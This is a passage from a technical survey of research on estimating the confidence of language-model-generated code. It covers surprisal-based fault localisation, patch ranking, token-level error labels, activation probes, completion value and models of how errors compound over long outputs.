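### Using the confidence to withhold revisions

Lin and colleagues withheld every revision below a chosen confidence threshold and measured how many of the rest were correct. For CodeLlama-70B on bugs, no revision had a whole-output score above 0.44 under exact match, so a developer who wanted at least a 70% chance of an exact match would have seen no suggestions. The focused scores with local scaling supported thresholds up to 0.73. On reviews, they supported thresholds from 0.41 to 0.90, and the minimum token probability reached the highest.

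Few revisions may receive high confidence scores, so a wide range of thresholds does not guarantee many usable suggestions. Lin and colleagues recommend a single Platt curve on the minimum token probability for most bug and vulnerability repair, since it adds almost no delay. For code review, they consider local scaling necessary, although it requires running an 8-billion-parameter embedding model for every revision.

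### Is surprising code more likely to be faulty?

A repair tool must also find the fault, and token probabilities can help locate it. If most published code is correct, a line to which a language model assigns low probability may contain a mistake. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues tested this idea in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), using 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects. Their model, which long predates today's language models, counted short sequences of tokens and gave extra weight to patterns in the same file.

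The researchers scored each line by the average of $-\log_2 p$ over its tokens. They call this entropy, but surprisal is a more precise name, because the score measures how improbable the written tokens are rather than how widely probability is spread over the alternatives. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 6.6 bits.

Faulty lines had higher surprisal on average than other lines. The difference was about 1.7 bits (0.56 standard deviations) for fixes that removed at most two lines, and 0.8 bits (0.26 standard deviations) for fixes of up to 30 lines. If surprisal followed a normal distribution with the same spread for faulty and other lines, these differences would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.57.

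In the networking library Netty, one line called `setSuccess` where it should have called `trySuccess`, which appeared three times earlier in the file. Fixing the call lowered the line's surprisal from 5.96 to 1.34 bits. But Ray and colleagues also give counterexamples. In one, a developer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line looked familiar, and the fix raised its surprisal by 5.75 bits. In another, a harmless new logging statement had high surprisal because nothing like it had appeared before.

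Faulty lines are also rare. The data contained about 660 unchanged lines for every line that a bug fix removed, so even a small share of surprising but correct lines produces many false alarms. Inspecting only the most surprising 5% of lines worked 17% better than picking lines at random. The result rose to more than double that of random selection after the researchers compared each line with others of the same type, such as loops or declarations, and accounted for how often each type had been faulty before. The method then performed about as well as two established bug-finding tools.

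Surprisal can also be high where code is merely hard to read. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared clean code with versions containing small constructs known to confuse programmers. Peaks in a language model's perplexity, a measure based on average surprisal, coincided with those constructs.

Larger language models did not make surprisal reliable on its own. In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) used three code models from 2022 and 2023 on 395 bugs from Defects4J. They hid one line at a time and measured its surprisal given the code before and after it, then used the surprisal scores to reorder the six most suspicious lines from existing fault-finding methods.

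| Method | Faulty line ranked first | Faulty line in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal alone, Code Llama | 5 | 41 |
| Surprisal alone, InCoder | 38 | 116 |
| Test-based ranking | 24 | 94 |
| Test-based, reordered with Code Llama | 25 | 145 |
| Test-based, reordered with InCoder | 55 | 141 |
| LLMAO | 87 | 149 |
| LLMAO, reordered with InCoder | 81 | 151 |

The test-based ranking treats a line as suspicious if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do. It often gives several lines the same score, and surprisal helps break these ties. The large gains in the top five are less impressive than they look, because a faulty line among the six candidates misses the top five only if it is ranked last. Ranking the faulty line first is harder, and Code Llama barely improved the test-based ranking on that measure. Reordering the candidates from LLMAO, a language model fine-tuned to find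 faults, reduced how often the faulty line came first.

### Ranking patches by the change in surprisal

Surprisal is more useful for comparing possible repairs at the same location, because much of the surrounding code stays the same. Yang and colleagues subtract the surprisal of the new code from that of the old. A positive difference means the patch made the code more predictable.

In one Defects4J bug, a line failed because the program had not checked for a missing object. The developer's fix lowered the surprisal by 0.25. A patch that passed the tests but was still wrong raised it by 1.18, and a patch that failed the tests raised it by 0.39. Ranking the patches by change in surprisal therefore puts the correct one first, but it puts the patch that failed the tests ahead of the wrong patch that passed them, which is the wrong order for a tool meant to find test-passing patches quickly.

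Such a tool can save time, because TBar, a program that builds patches from templates, spent 92% of its total time running tests. Yang and colleagues sorted TBar's candidate patches by change in surprisal for 72 bugs where it had produced a test-passing patch. That patch moved up the list for 60 bugs and down for 12. It moved up 24 places on average, but the median was only five, so a few large improvements account for much of the average.

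They also looked at patches that had already passed their tests. For each of 197 bugs, exactly one of several such patches was correct. The change in surprisal ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs (64%), compared with 85 for Shibboleth, an earlier patch-ranking tool. On a separate set of 2,147 patches, 90% of the patches it classified as correct were correct, but it identified only 62% of the incorrect ones. Panther, a trained classifier, identified 70%.

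These results may partly reflect memorization. The developers' fixes come from open-source projects and had been public for years, so the models could have been trained on the corrected code. A model would assign higher probability to the tokens of a fix in its training data than to those of an incorrect patch generated later.

### Combining token probabilities with test results

*FLARE* (Yao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities as one input to a small model that finds faults. The model was trained on 10,504 faulty programs written by 11 language models, each with its first wrong token marked. For every name, operator or keyword, it receives the text, its grammatical type and the product of its token probabilities. Unlike plain left-to-right surprisal, it can also use the rest of the program as context. A line's suspicion score is the highest score of any item in it.

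On 100 failed programs from LiveCodeBench, FLARE ranked the first faulty line highest in 67 cases, compared with 63 for LLMAO and 51 for a language model asked directly. This comparison does not isolate the contribution of token probabilities, because FLARE also learns from the code itself.

The researchers then gave the suspicious line to the model that wrote the program and asked for a revision, for up to five rounds. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench tasks GPT-4o-mini solved with different feedback. It solved 44% on its first attempt.

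| Feedback | One revision per round | Ten revisions per round |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| Suspicious lines only | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 65.1% |

With ten revisions per round and both kinds of feedback, scoring each line by the average of its items instead of the highest lowered the success rate from 65.1% to 59.4%. An average can hide one bad token among many good ones, a problem that using the minimum token probability also avoids. With the full method, the success rate of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 58.9% to 89.7%.

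Finding the suspicious lines was often not enough to repair the program. Yao and colleagues examined 418 programs that were still wrong after the last round. In 253 of them, the language model failed to produce the necessary change even though the lines flagged as suspicious were useful places to look. In another 88, it had misunderstood the task, so the whole approach was wrong rather than a particular line.

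## Finding which lines and tokens are wrong

A low confidence score for a whole program doesn't show the developer where the fault is. A tool that points to particular lines needs a separate score for each line or token. Testing those scores requires programs in which someone has marked every wrong token. Gros and Devanbu built such a dataset from more than 2,700 generated programs and compared four ways of predicting which parts would need editing.

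### Labelling tokens by the smallest repair

The dataset starts from 1,775 problems in four collections. HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench contain self-contained Python problems. The fourth is a sample of 200 problems from RepoCod, which asks for functions that belong to popular GitHub projects. Gros and Devanbu produced the labels in four steps:

1. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, each write one program per problem at temperature 0.
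2. The researchers run each program's tests.
3. Two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, try to repair each failing program with as few changes as possible. They see details of the failed tests and, where one exists, a reference solution. Of the repairs that pass every test, the researchers keep the one that changes or inserts the fewest lines.
4. A comparison program lines up the original with the repair to find which tokens the repair left unchanged.

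In one HumanEval+ problem, the function must rotate the digits of a number, or reverse them if the requested shift is larger than the number of digits. GPT-4o's program had one wrong token, a `>=` in the comparison, so the repair changed only that token.

If neither model finds a repair, the researchers compare the program with the reference solution instead, or discard the program if it has no reference solution. The table shows what happened to GPT-4o's failing programs.

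| Collection | Failing programs | Repaired by a model | Compared with reference | Discarded | Average share of tokens a model's repair changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 16% |
| MBPP+ | 83 | 54 | 26 | 3 | 18% |
| LiveCodeBench | 694 | 293 | 0 | 401 | 46% |
| RepoCod sample | 151 | 65 | 84 | 2 | 28% |

These labels are most informative when the repair is small. On LiveCodeBench, the smallest repair changed nearly half of the program, which is closer to a rewrite than a bug fix. Comparisons with a reference solution are worse, because two correct functions can have little text in common, so they can mark correct code as wrong. They marked 64% of the tokens in the RepoCod programs that needed them, and they produced more than half of the labels for failing RepoCod programs.

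Discarding programs also raises the share of correct ones in the dataset. GPT-4o solved 46% of the original problems, but 60% of the remaining programs pass their tests, because the discarded programs are failures that stronger models could not repair.

When a bug has several possible fixes, as in the earlier `return age > 18`, the token labels depend on which fix is chosen. If the chosen fix changes the operator, a method that flags `18` is scored as having one false alarm and one missed error, even though a developer who looked there would have found the bug. Line labels avoid this because both fixes are on the same line. They don't help when the possible fixes are on different lines, such as correcting an index where the program computes it or where it uses it. Gros and Devanbu call their labels approximate, and suspect that no algorithm could decide in general whether a patch is minimal.

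### Four ways to score a line

The simplest of the four methods uses the writing model's own token probabilities and gives each line the lowest probability among its tokens.

In multisampling, the model writes five more programs for the same problem at temperature 0.8. If a token of the original program survives in three of the five, its confidence is 0.6. A line's confidence is the average of its tokens' confidences.

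Researchers can also ask the model that wrote the program to reason about the code in writing and then give a probability for each line. Every token then takes the confidence of its line.

The last method is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Gros and Devanbu tested probes on Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC and the Brier skill score before and after Platt scaling, using data from all four collections.

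| Code written by | Method | Line AUROC | Line skill | Token AUROC | Token skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 → 0.03 | 0.61 | −0.28 → 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | Multisampling | 0.72 | −0.13 → 0.13 | 0.73 | −0.16 → 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | Asking the model | 0.75 | −0.18 → 0.17 | 0.72 | −0.11 → 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Probe, 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.13 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Probe, 7B | 0.78 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
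| Qwen | Token probability | 0.55 | −1.18 → 0.01 | 0.52 | −0.62 → 0.00 |
| Qwen | Multisampling | 0.72 | 0.01 → 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.17 |
| Qwen | Asking the model | 0.71 | −0.72 → 0.10 | 0.65 | −0.35 → 0.04 |
| Qwen | Probe, 7B | 0.83 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.23 → 0.25 |

Qwen's token probabilities are barely better than chance at ranking wrong lines below correct ones. After rescaling, their ECE is close to zero, but so is their skill, which is another case of bucket collapse. The probes have useful skill even before rescaling because they are trained to fit the labels. The other methods need labelled programs for rescaling.

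Three of the four methods can score code before the program is finished. Token probabilities are available immediately. A probe can score a line as soon as the model has written it, because the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. Multisampling can run in parallel with the original generation, but Gros and Devanbu compared complete programs. They also gave the model the whole program when prompting it for its confidence.

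### Why samples reveal more than token probabilities

Multisampling uses the same model as the token probabilities but is much better at ranking lines and tokens by how likely they are to be wrong. One reason is that a token probability describes only a single step, given everything before it.

Suppose a model writes a function that loads settings. In 80% of its attempts the function reads the file as JSON, and in the other 20% as CSV. In a CSV version, the token `csv` has a probability of 0.2, but the tokens after it, which loop over rows and pick out columns, can all have probabilities near 1. If the developer wanted JSON, those later tokens have to change too. Across many samples, they appear in only about a fifth of the programs.

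*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) reports this weakness of token probabilities and describes an earlier system that compares samples. The system draws 31 completions from a model with 5 billion parameters and shows the developer the most probable one. It treats all 31 as programs the developer might have wanted, and marks parts of the suggestion as "unsure" where the completions disagree.

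The system chooses the marks by estimating how useful they would be. In the simplest version, an unmarked token earns 1 point if the developer keeps it and loses 1 if the developer deletes it. A marked token earns only 0.7 if kept, because the developer spends time checking it, but loses only 0.3 if deleted. If the developer keeps a token with probability $q$, the expected points are

$$\text{unmarked: } q - (1-q) = 2q - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{marked: } 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

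Marking the token is better when $q$ is below 0.7. In the invented example, the system would mark the whole passage that handles CSV, including the tokens with probabilities near 1. The full version also adds a fixed penalty each time an edit starts and makes the marked regions follow the program's syntax, so it tends to mark a whole expression instead of scattered tokens.

Johnson and colleagues tested the system on 45,000 completions in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python, using the code in the original file as the correct answer. They measured F1, which combines the share of marked tokens that needed editing with the share of tokens needing editing that were marked. The system scored 72%. Marking every token whose probability was below a fixed threshold scored 61% to 64%, depending on the threshold. Applying a threshold to the product of all probabilities so far scored 30% to 42%. That product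 can never rise, so once it falls below the threshold, every later token is marked.

The system's advantage was smaller on the researchers' own measure of usefulness. It scored 84.4 points more than marking nothing, but marking as much as possible scored 81.8 points more, so most of the benefit on that measure came from general caution rather than from finding the right tokens.

The same method can shorten a suggestion by ending it where the samples start to differ too much. This gave a better balance of correct and incorrect characters than stopping at the first improbable token. But the 2023 implementation took between one second and one minute per suggestion, which is slow for a developer who is typing. Gros and Devanbu's version of multisampling skips the search for the best marks and needs only five extra programs.

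Like the sampling methods for whole programs, both miss a bug that appears in every sample. They can also flag working code that the model could have written differently.

### How the probe works

As a language model processes code, each layer computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. The final layer's vector determines the next-token probabilities, but vectors from earlier layers may contain information about the code that those probabilities don't show.

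Gros and Devanbu's probe condenses each token's middle-layer vector to 32 numbers. To score a line, it takes the highest value of each of the 32 numbers across the line's tokens. A logistic regression then turns these 32 maxima into the probability that the line needs no edit. The same procedure works for a single token or a whole program.

Using the highest value, like using the minimum token probability, keeps the other tokens in a long line from masking one suspicious token. Averaging achieved about the same skill, perhaps because training can adapt the 32 numbers to either method.

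The researchers trained the condensing step and the logistic regression together on labelled tokens, lines and programs, minimising the Brier score. The language model stayed unchanged, so they could compute its vectors once and reuse them. Of the design choices they varied, the choice of language model affected skill most. Vectors from the last layer gave the worst results, which fits the idea that this layer specialises in predicting the next token.

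GPT-4o's activations are not public, so the probes for its code use the activations of Qwen models given the same problem and code. These probes can't detect uncertainty that existed only inside GPT-4o. For code written by the 7B Qwen model, a probe on that model reaches a line skill of 0.33, while a probe on the separate 0.5B model reaches 0.31. On familiar kinds of problems, then, access to the model that wrote the code adds little, even when that model is also the larger one.

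*CoHalLo* (2025) describes a probe that tries to rebuild a program's syntax tree, the nested structure of its statements and expressions, from a model's hidden vectors. The method flags code the model may have misunderstood by finding where the rebuilt tree differs from the real one. This could catch structural confusion, but a wrong operator or constant may leave the shape of the tree unchanged.

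### The drop on unfamiliar code

In the results above, Gros and Devanbu trained and tested the probes on different programs from the same four collections. A company's own code may resemble none of them. To test the probes on unfamiliar code, Gros and Devanbu trained each one on three collections and scored it on the fourth. The table gives line skill after rescaling, with GPT-4o's code before the slash and Qwen's after it.

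| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.01 / −0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Multisampling | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.13 |
| Asking the model | 0.36 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.39 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Probe, 0.5B | 0.00 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.04 |
| Probe, 7B | 0.00 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

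On RepoCod, the only collection from real projects, the 7B probe has a skill of 0.01 and a line-level AUROC of 0.57 for Qwen's code. The same design reached a skill of 0.33 and a line-level AUROC of 0.83 over the four collections together.

Unfamiliar code doesn't explain the whole difference, because the collections also vary in difficulty. Estimated from patch sizes, about 2% of GPT-4o's tokens are wrong in HumanEval+, compared with about 49% in the RepoCod sample. Simply predicting each collection's base rate for all its tokens would give a token skill of about 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.08 for Qwen in the combined data. A probe can gain this part of its skill by recognising the type of problem. The second test removes that advantage by scoring the probe on each collection against that collection's own base rate.

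Multisampling did best on RepoCod. Gros and Devanbu suggest that the models' samples reflect what they learned about each project from GitHub code. The labels may also have helped. If five samples word a function differently, its tokens get low confidence, and comparing the function with a differently worded reference solution marks many of the same tokens as wrong. Some of multisampling's skill may therefore come from predicting differences in wording rather than faults.

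Asking the model worked well on short, self-contained problems but barely worked on RepoCod. No method is best everywhere, so a team would have to test them on its own code before relying on one.

Probes can sometimes transfer further than these results suggest. Gros and Devanbu applied the 0.5B probe, trained only on code, to 1,200 answers in ordinary English, some of which contained false statements. Its AUROC was 0.72, though its scores had to be rescaled again to reach a skill of 0.07. *CodeTD* (2026) reports a detector that transfers between code benchmarks and between models. The detector analyses the pattern of attention between the prompt and the generated code and classifies the program as a whole, so a developer would still have to find the faulty line.

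### Finding the wrong line or only the wrong program

A method can have a high line AUROC without being able to locate errors within a program. Suppose a model writes two ten-line programs, one entirely correct and the other with four wrong lines. The method gives every line in the correct program a confidence of 0.9 and every line in the faulty program 0.5. The 16 correct lines and 4 wrong lines form 64 pairs. The correct line scores higher in 40 of them and ties in 24, so the AUROC is $(40 + 12)/64 = 0.81$. But within the faulty program, the wrong lines have the same score as the correct ones.

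Gros and Devanbu calculate AUROC over lines from all programs together, so their results mix the ability to identify faulty programs with the ability to find the faulty lines within a program. A developer who already knows that a program fails its tests only needs to find the faulty lines.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) test LLM uncertainty on SALT, a benchmark of six tasks that each have exactly one correct answer. Models multiply matrices, compute a second kind of matrix product, translate DNA sequences by a fixed rule, draw logical conclusions, list words of a given kind from a text, and predict what a Python function will return. None of the tasks involves writing code, so the results apply to generated programs only by analogy.

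The researchers tested 55 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 1,748 problems. They divided each answer into lines and into atoms, the smallest meaningful units. In a matrix, each row is a line and each number is an atom. A line or atom is correct only if it exactly matches the one in the same position in the true answer.

Single answers avoid the problem of bugs with several fixes, and they remove random labelling errors, which can hide a good score. For data with equal numbers of correct and wrong units, Amit and colleagues work out that if a share $f$ of the labels is wrong at random, the AUROC moves towards 0.5 by about

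$$f \times |2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1|$$

If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a method with a true AUROC of 0.83 would score about 0.76. Errors in patch labels are not random, so they could shift a result further, in either direction.

Under strict matching by position, if a model skips one number, every later number is out of place and counts as wrong, even if the model calculated it correctly. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, measured accuracy rose, most of all on the logic task.

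### Why smaller units are harder to rank

When Amit and colleagues pooled units from all answers, confidence based mainly on token probabilities was significantly better at ranking lines than at ranking atoms. When they compared atoms only within the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. At that level, a tool might flag a doubtful answer or row but often misidentify which number in it is wrong.

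A line's score combines evidence from more tokens, which may explain part of the difference. A line also counts as wrong if any of its atoms is wrong, so its label depends more on how difficult the whole answer is. The difference is in the same direction but smaller in Gros and Devanbu's data. The 7B probe's AUROC for Qwen's code is 0.83 for lines and 0.79 for tokens.

Scores based on token probabilities were significantly better than the model's stated confidence in SALT, at both calibration and ranking, but worse in the study of generated code. One likely reason is that SALT's answers leave no room for harmless choices such as variable names, so a low probability is more likely to reflect real uncertainty about the answer.

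The product ranked SALT's atoms and lines better than the other formulas for combining token probabilities. It penalizes length, which may help in these tasks because a number with more digits has more chances to contain a mistake.

Reasoning made the answers more accurate but the ranking, measured by AUROC, worse. Amit and colleagues found this both when they compared models trained to reason with otherwise similar models and when they asked ordinary models to work step by step. The size of the fall in AUROC is unclear, because a detailed breakdown gives a median of about 5% for models trained to reason, while the main results put it at 23%.

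The researchers scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A model that has already worked out a number only has to copy it into the answer, so the copied tokens can have high probabilities even if the number is wrong. Code that a model drafts in its reasoning and then repeats as its final output could have the same problem.

Confidence also became less reliable towards the end of long answers. Models made more mistakes there, but their average token probability did not fall to match. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end.

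## How an early mistake affects the code that follows

A model's confidence can stay high after a mistake in its code. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so a later token can have a high probability because it fits the mistake.

### Confident code after a wrong loop bound

The function below should average each run of `k` neighbouring values in a list.

```python
def moving_averages(values, k):
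    """Return the average of each run of k neighbouring values."""
    result = []
    for i in range(len(values) - k):
        window = values[i:i + k]
        result.append(sum(window) / k)
    return result
```

For the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 with `k = 2`, the correct result is 3, 5 and 7. This version returns only 3 and 5 because the loop stops one step early. The bound should be `len(values) - k + 1`, so the wrong token is the closing bracket the model wrote instead of `+`.

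Suppose the model gave `+` a probability of 0.7 and the bracket 0.3, and sampling picked the bracket. The three lines after the loop header are the same in the correct version, so their tokens can have high probabilities in both programs. If the other 44 tokens average 0.98, the function's average token probability is 0.965 with the bug and about 0.974 without it.

One mistake can also make a second one more likely. Suppose the program later needs the number of averages to label a chart. The model has already written `len(values) - k` once and may well copy it. The bracket that had a probability of 0.3 in the loop might now have 0.95, because it matches the earlier code. No score based on that line's token probabilities would then reveal the second mistake.

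But later code can also repair the mistake. The line `result.append(sum(values[-k:]) / k)` after the loop would add the missing average for any list with at least `k` values. If the function then passes its tests, even the bracket counts as correct under the patch label.

### Completion value

Completion value is the probability that a given model, continuing from a given prefix, will finish with a correct program. It describes the effect of a token while the program is unfinished. It depends on the model and the decoding method as well as the prefix, since a stronger model may produce a correct program from a prefix where a weaker one fails.

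Suppose the completion value just before the bracket is 0.60. After `+` it is 0.78, because the model could still get a later line wrong. After the bracket it is 0.18, because the model sometimes repairs the loop. Every finished program has to continue with one of these two tokens, so the value before the choice is the weighted average of the values after it:

$$0.7 \times 0.78 + 0.3 \times 0.18 = 0.546 + 0.054 = 0.60$$

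The same holds for any number of possible tokens. If $V(s)$ is the completion value of prefix $s$, then

$$V(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, V(s, t)$$

where $V(s, t)$ is the value after adding token $t$. Sampling the next token therefore leaves the expected completion value unchanged. Here, the value rises by 0.18 with probability 0.7 and falls by 0.42 with probability 0.3, and the two effects cancel. A decoding method that always chose `+` would raise the value to 0.78, but it would need some way of knowing which token was better.

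A token is harmful if it lowers the completion value. In this example the bracket is harmful, even if the model later repairs the loop.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes a way to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to end up correct. The researchers let a model continue from the same prefix many times and count how many of the finished answers are correct. For code, they suggest checking correctness with a comprehensive set of tests.

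In one example, GPT-4o worked on a mathematics problem that it had a 0.31 chance of solving. The researchers ran 529 continuations after each token to find "pivotal tokens", which changed the chance of success by at least 0.2. One was the word "negative", which turned probable failure into probable success although the model had given another word a higher probability (0.66 against 0.31). Other tokens had probabilities of 0.1 or less but were not pivotal. A low probability is therefore a poor guide to whether a token is harmful.

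Pivotal tokens often aren't mistakes. In a Python example, the model had to write a condition linking two numbers, `num` and `other`. Either name could begin a valid condition, but the model was more likely to finish the code correctly after `other`. The researchers trained Phi-4 to prefer the better token in such pairs, and its score on HumanEval+ rose from 77.9% to 81.9%.

Measuring completion value after each of the 45 tokens in `moving_averages`, with 529 continuations per token, would require almost 24,000 programs. With 20 continuations per token, an estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.11, which is too large to detect most harmful tokens. The Phi-4 researchers reduce the work by comparing the values at the two ends of a passage and splitting the passage only if the values differ enough. This can miss a harmful token that the model recovers from within the same passage, because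 the value may then be the same at both ends.

### The independent-error model

A well-known argument predicts that long outputs from language models will almost always fail. Suppose each token has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, whatever came before it. Suppose also that any wrong token ruins the program and that later tokens never repair it. The first token is right with probability $1 - e$, the first two with probability $(1 - e)^2$, and all $n$ with probability

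$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, a 500-token program succeeds 61% of the time. The table shows how quickly the success rate changes with the error rate and program length.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to 2023 work by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and by Dziri and colleagues. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time were "doomed".

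The same formula can support a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1 - e)}$$

With $e = 0.001$, success falls to 50% at 693 tokens. Halving the error rate lets the model write 1,386 tokens with the same chance of success, even though accuracy per token rises by only 0.05 percentage points, which would barely show on a short test.

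### When errors cluster at a few decisions

The independent-error model assigns the same risk to a closing bracket that the grammar requires as to a choice between two algorithms. In real programs, the risk varies from token to token. The drift points that He and colleagues marked were mostly at the start of a line, where the language model selects the next step.

Suppose a 500-token program contains five real decisions, each with a 2% chance of error, and the other tokens are almost never wrong. The success rate is $0.98^5$, or about 90%, compared with 61% for a program of the same length under the independent-error model.

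Much of that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors. The five decisions produce an average of 0.1 errors per program, while 500 tokens at $e = 0.001$ produce 0.5. If each of the five decisions had a 10% chance of error, the average would also be 0.5 and the success rate would be 59%. Concentrating the same average number of errors in fewer places does not make a program more likely to be correct.

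Clustering helps if errors are concentrated in certain programs. Suppose half of a model's programs have no risk of error and the other half have an error rate of 0.002 per token. The average error rate is still 0.001, but 68% of 500-token programs succeed, because more of the errors fall in programs that have already failed.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues propose a formula with two error rates. In it, $k$ of the $n$ tokens are "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world:

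$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1 - e_{\text{other}})^{n-k}$$

How the chance of success changes with length depends on how fast $k$ grows. If $k$ stops growing, longer outputs are no riskier than shorter ones. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of the length, the chance of success falls far more slowly than exponentially.

There is little evidence that $k$ grows slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements in which key tokens make up 5% to 10% of ordinary text. If that share stayed fixed, $k$ would grow in proportion to length and the success rate would again decline exponentially. In a 500-token program, 5% is 25 tokens, and a 2% error rate at each gives a success rate of 60%, almost the same as in the original model. Code could easily behave this way, since a program with twice as many lines usually requires more decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that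 nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

In the follow-up *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) define each error rate as the chance of a mistake given that all earlier decisions were correct. Rates defined this way can be multiplied without assuming that errors are independent, as in the chain rule of probability. They also re-examine experiments in which accuracy fell steeply with length. In their reading, accuracy fell with features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, rather than with the number of tokens. They concede that reliability is still hard to achieve when a longer task involves more hard decisions.

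### A formal limit on reliability

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the pessimistic argument a more general mathematical form. The output counts as acceptable if its distance from a reference answer is within some tolerance. If every token has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of exceeding that tolerance by itself, then for an output of $L$ tokens

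$$P(\text{failure}) \ge 1 - \gamma\, e^{-\epsilon L}$$

The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and shrinks as earlier errors use up the tolerance. For code with a complete specification, Majumdar finds no limit in the task itself, so any limit comes from generating the answer one token at a time.

The theorem applies only if adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference, meaning that later code can't undo an error. Majumdar suggests using the number of failed tests as the distance for code, but that number doesn't meet this condition, because the line that repairs `moving_averages` would lower it.

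The bound may also be very weak for code because $\epsilon$ has to apply at every step, including brackets that the model almost never gets wrong. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and $\gamma$ at 1, the theorem guarantees only that the failure rate is at least 0.05% over 500 tokens.

Majumdar also argues that errors spread less in code than in poetry, because tokens in code depend mostly on their neighbours. The supporting measurements on HumanEval and MBPP covered 32 token positions, so they would have missed many links between distant lines. The mathematical result for code also allows exponential decline, so it doesn't show that code is safer.

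An error can break a program even if the surrounding tokens are unaffected. The wrong bound in `moving_averages` leaves the rest of the code unchanged, but the function fails any test that checks the last average.

### What models write after a wrong token

In *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied what happens after a model's first wrong token. They used a 224-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Java, which failed to predict 14.5% of the tokens in their test code. They let the model continue after such failures, and two doctoral students with Java experience judged 383 of the completions. A completion was acceptable if it matched the next ten tokens of the original code or did the same thing.

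Only 4.2% of the completions that followed a wrong token were acceptable, compared with 46.7% of completions from randomly chosen places in the code. Sun and colleagues used this result to justify stopping generation early.

The comparison does not show how much harm the wrong token did. The model also got the first token wrong at some of the random places. If it did so 14.5% of the time there too, about 54% of the completions with a correct first token were acceptable. More importantly, a model tends to make mistakes where the code is hard to predict, and the tokens after that point may be hard to predict as well.

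*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on code where programmers had previously made mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy was 12% there, compared with 30% on ordinary code. Of the bugs the models produced, 44% were identical to the historical ones. The same places are apparently difficult for programmers and models, even when the prefix is correct.

Errors in the prefix are also associated with errors of the same type in the completion. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had CodeGen models with 350 million to 16 billion parameters write function bodies for 100,000 Python files from GitHub. A static analyser looked for problems such as undefined names and unused variables. If the existing code contained one type of problem, the model was 7 to 200 times more likely to add another of that type.

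Ding and colleagues suggest that the models imitate patterns in the prefix. The copied loop bound in the earlier example would be a case of this. But the files also differ in other ways. For example, a project may rely on names that the analyser can't resolve, which would trigger the same warning in both the old code and the new. Separating the two explanations requires changing only the prefix.

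### Planting a mistake in the prefix

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used HumanEval to test how models complete code that already contains a mistake. They replaced one operator in a correct solution with its opposite, such as `+` with `-`, and kept the change only if the altered program failed a test. They cut the program off after the altered operator and asked a model to finish it. For comparison, they also had the model complete the same prefix with the original operator.

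An altered operator in unfinished code is a potential bug, because it causes an error only with some completions. In one problem, a function must report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The altered prefix subtracts each transaction instead of adding it, so the usual check, `if balance < 0`, gives the wrong answer. A model could still finish the function correctly by checking for `balance > 0`.

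The pass rate from a fixed prefix estimates its completion value, so the table shows how one changed operator affects the average value across problems. The last two rows show attempts to limit the damage.

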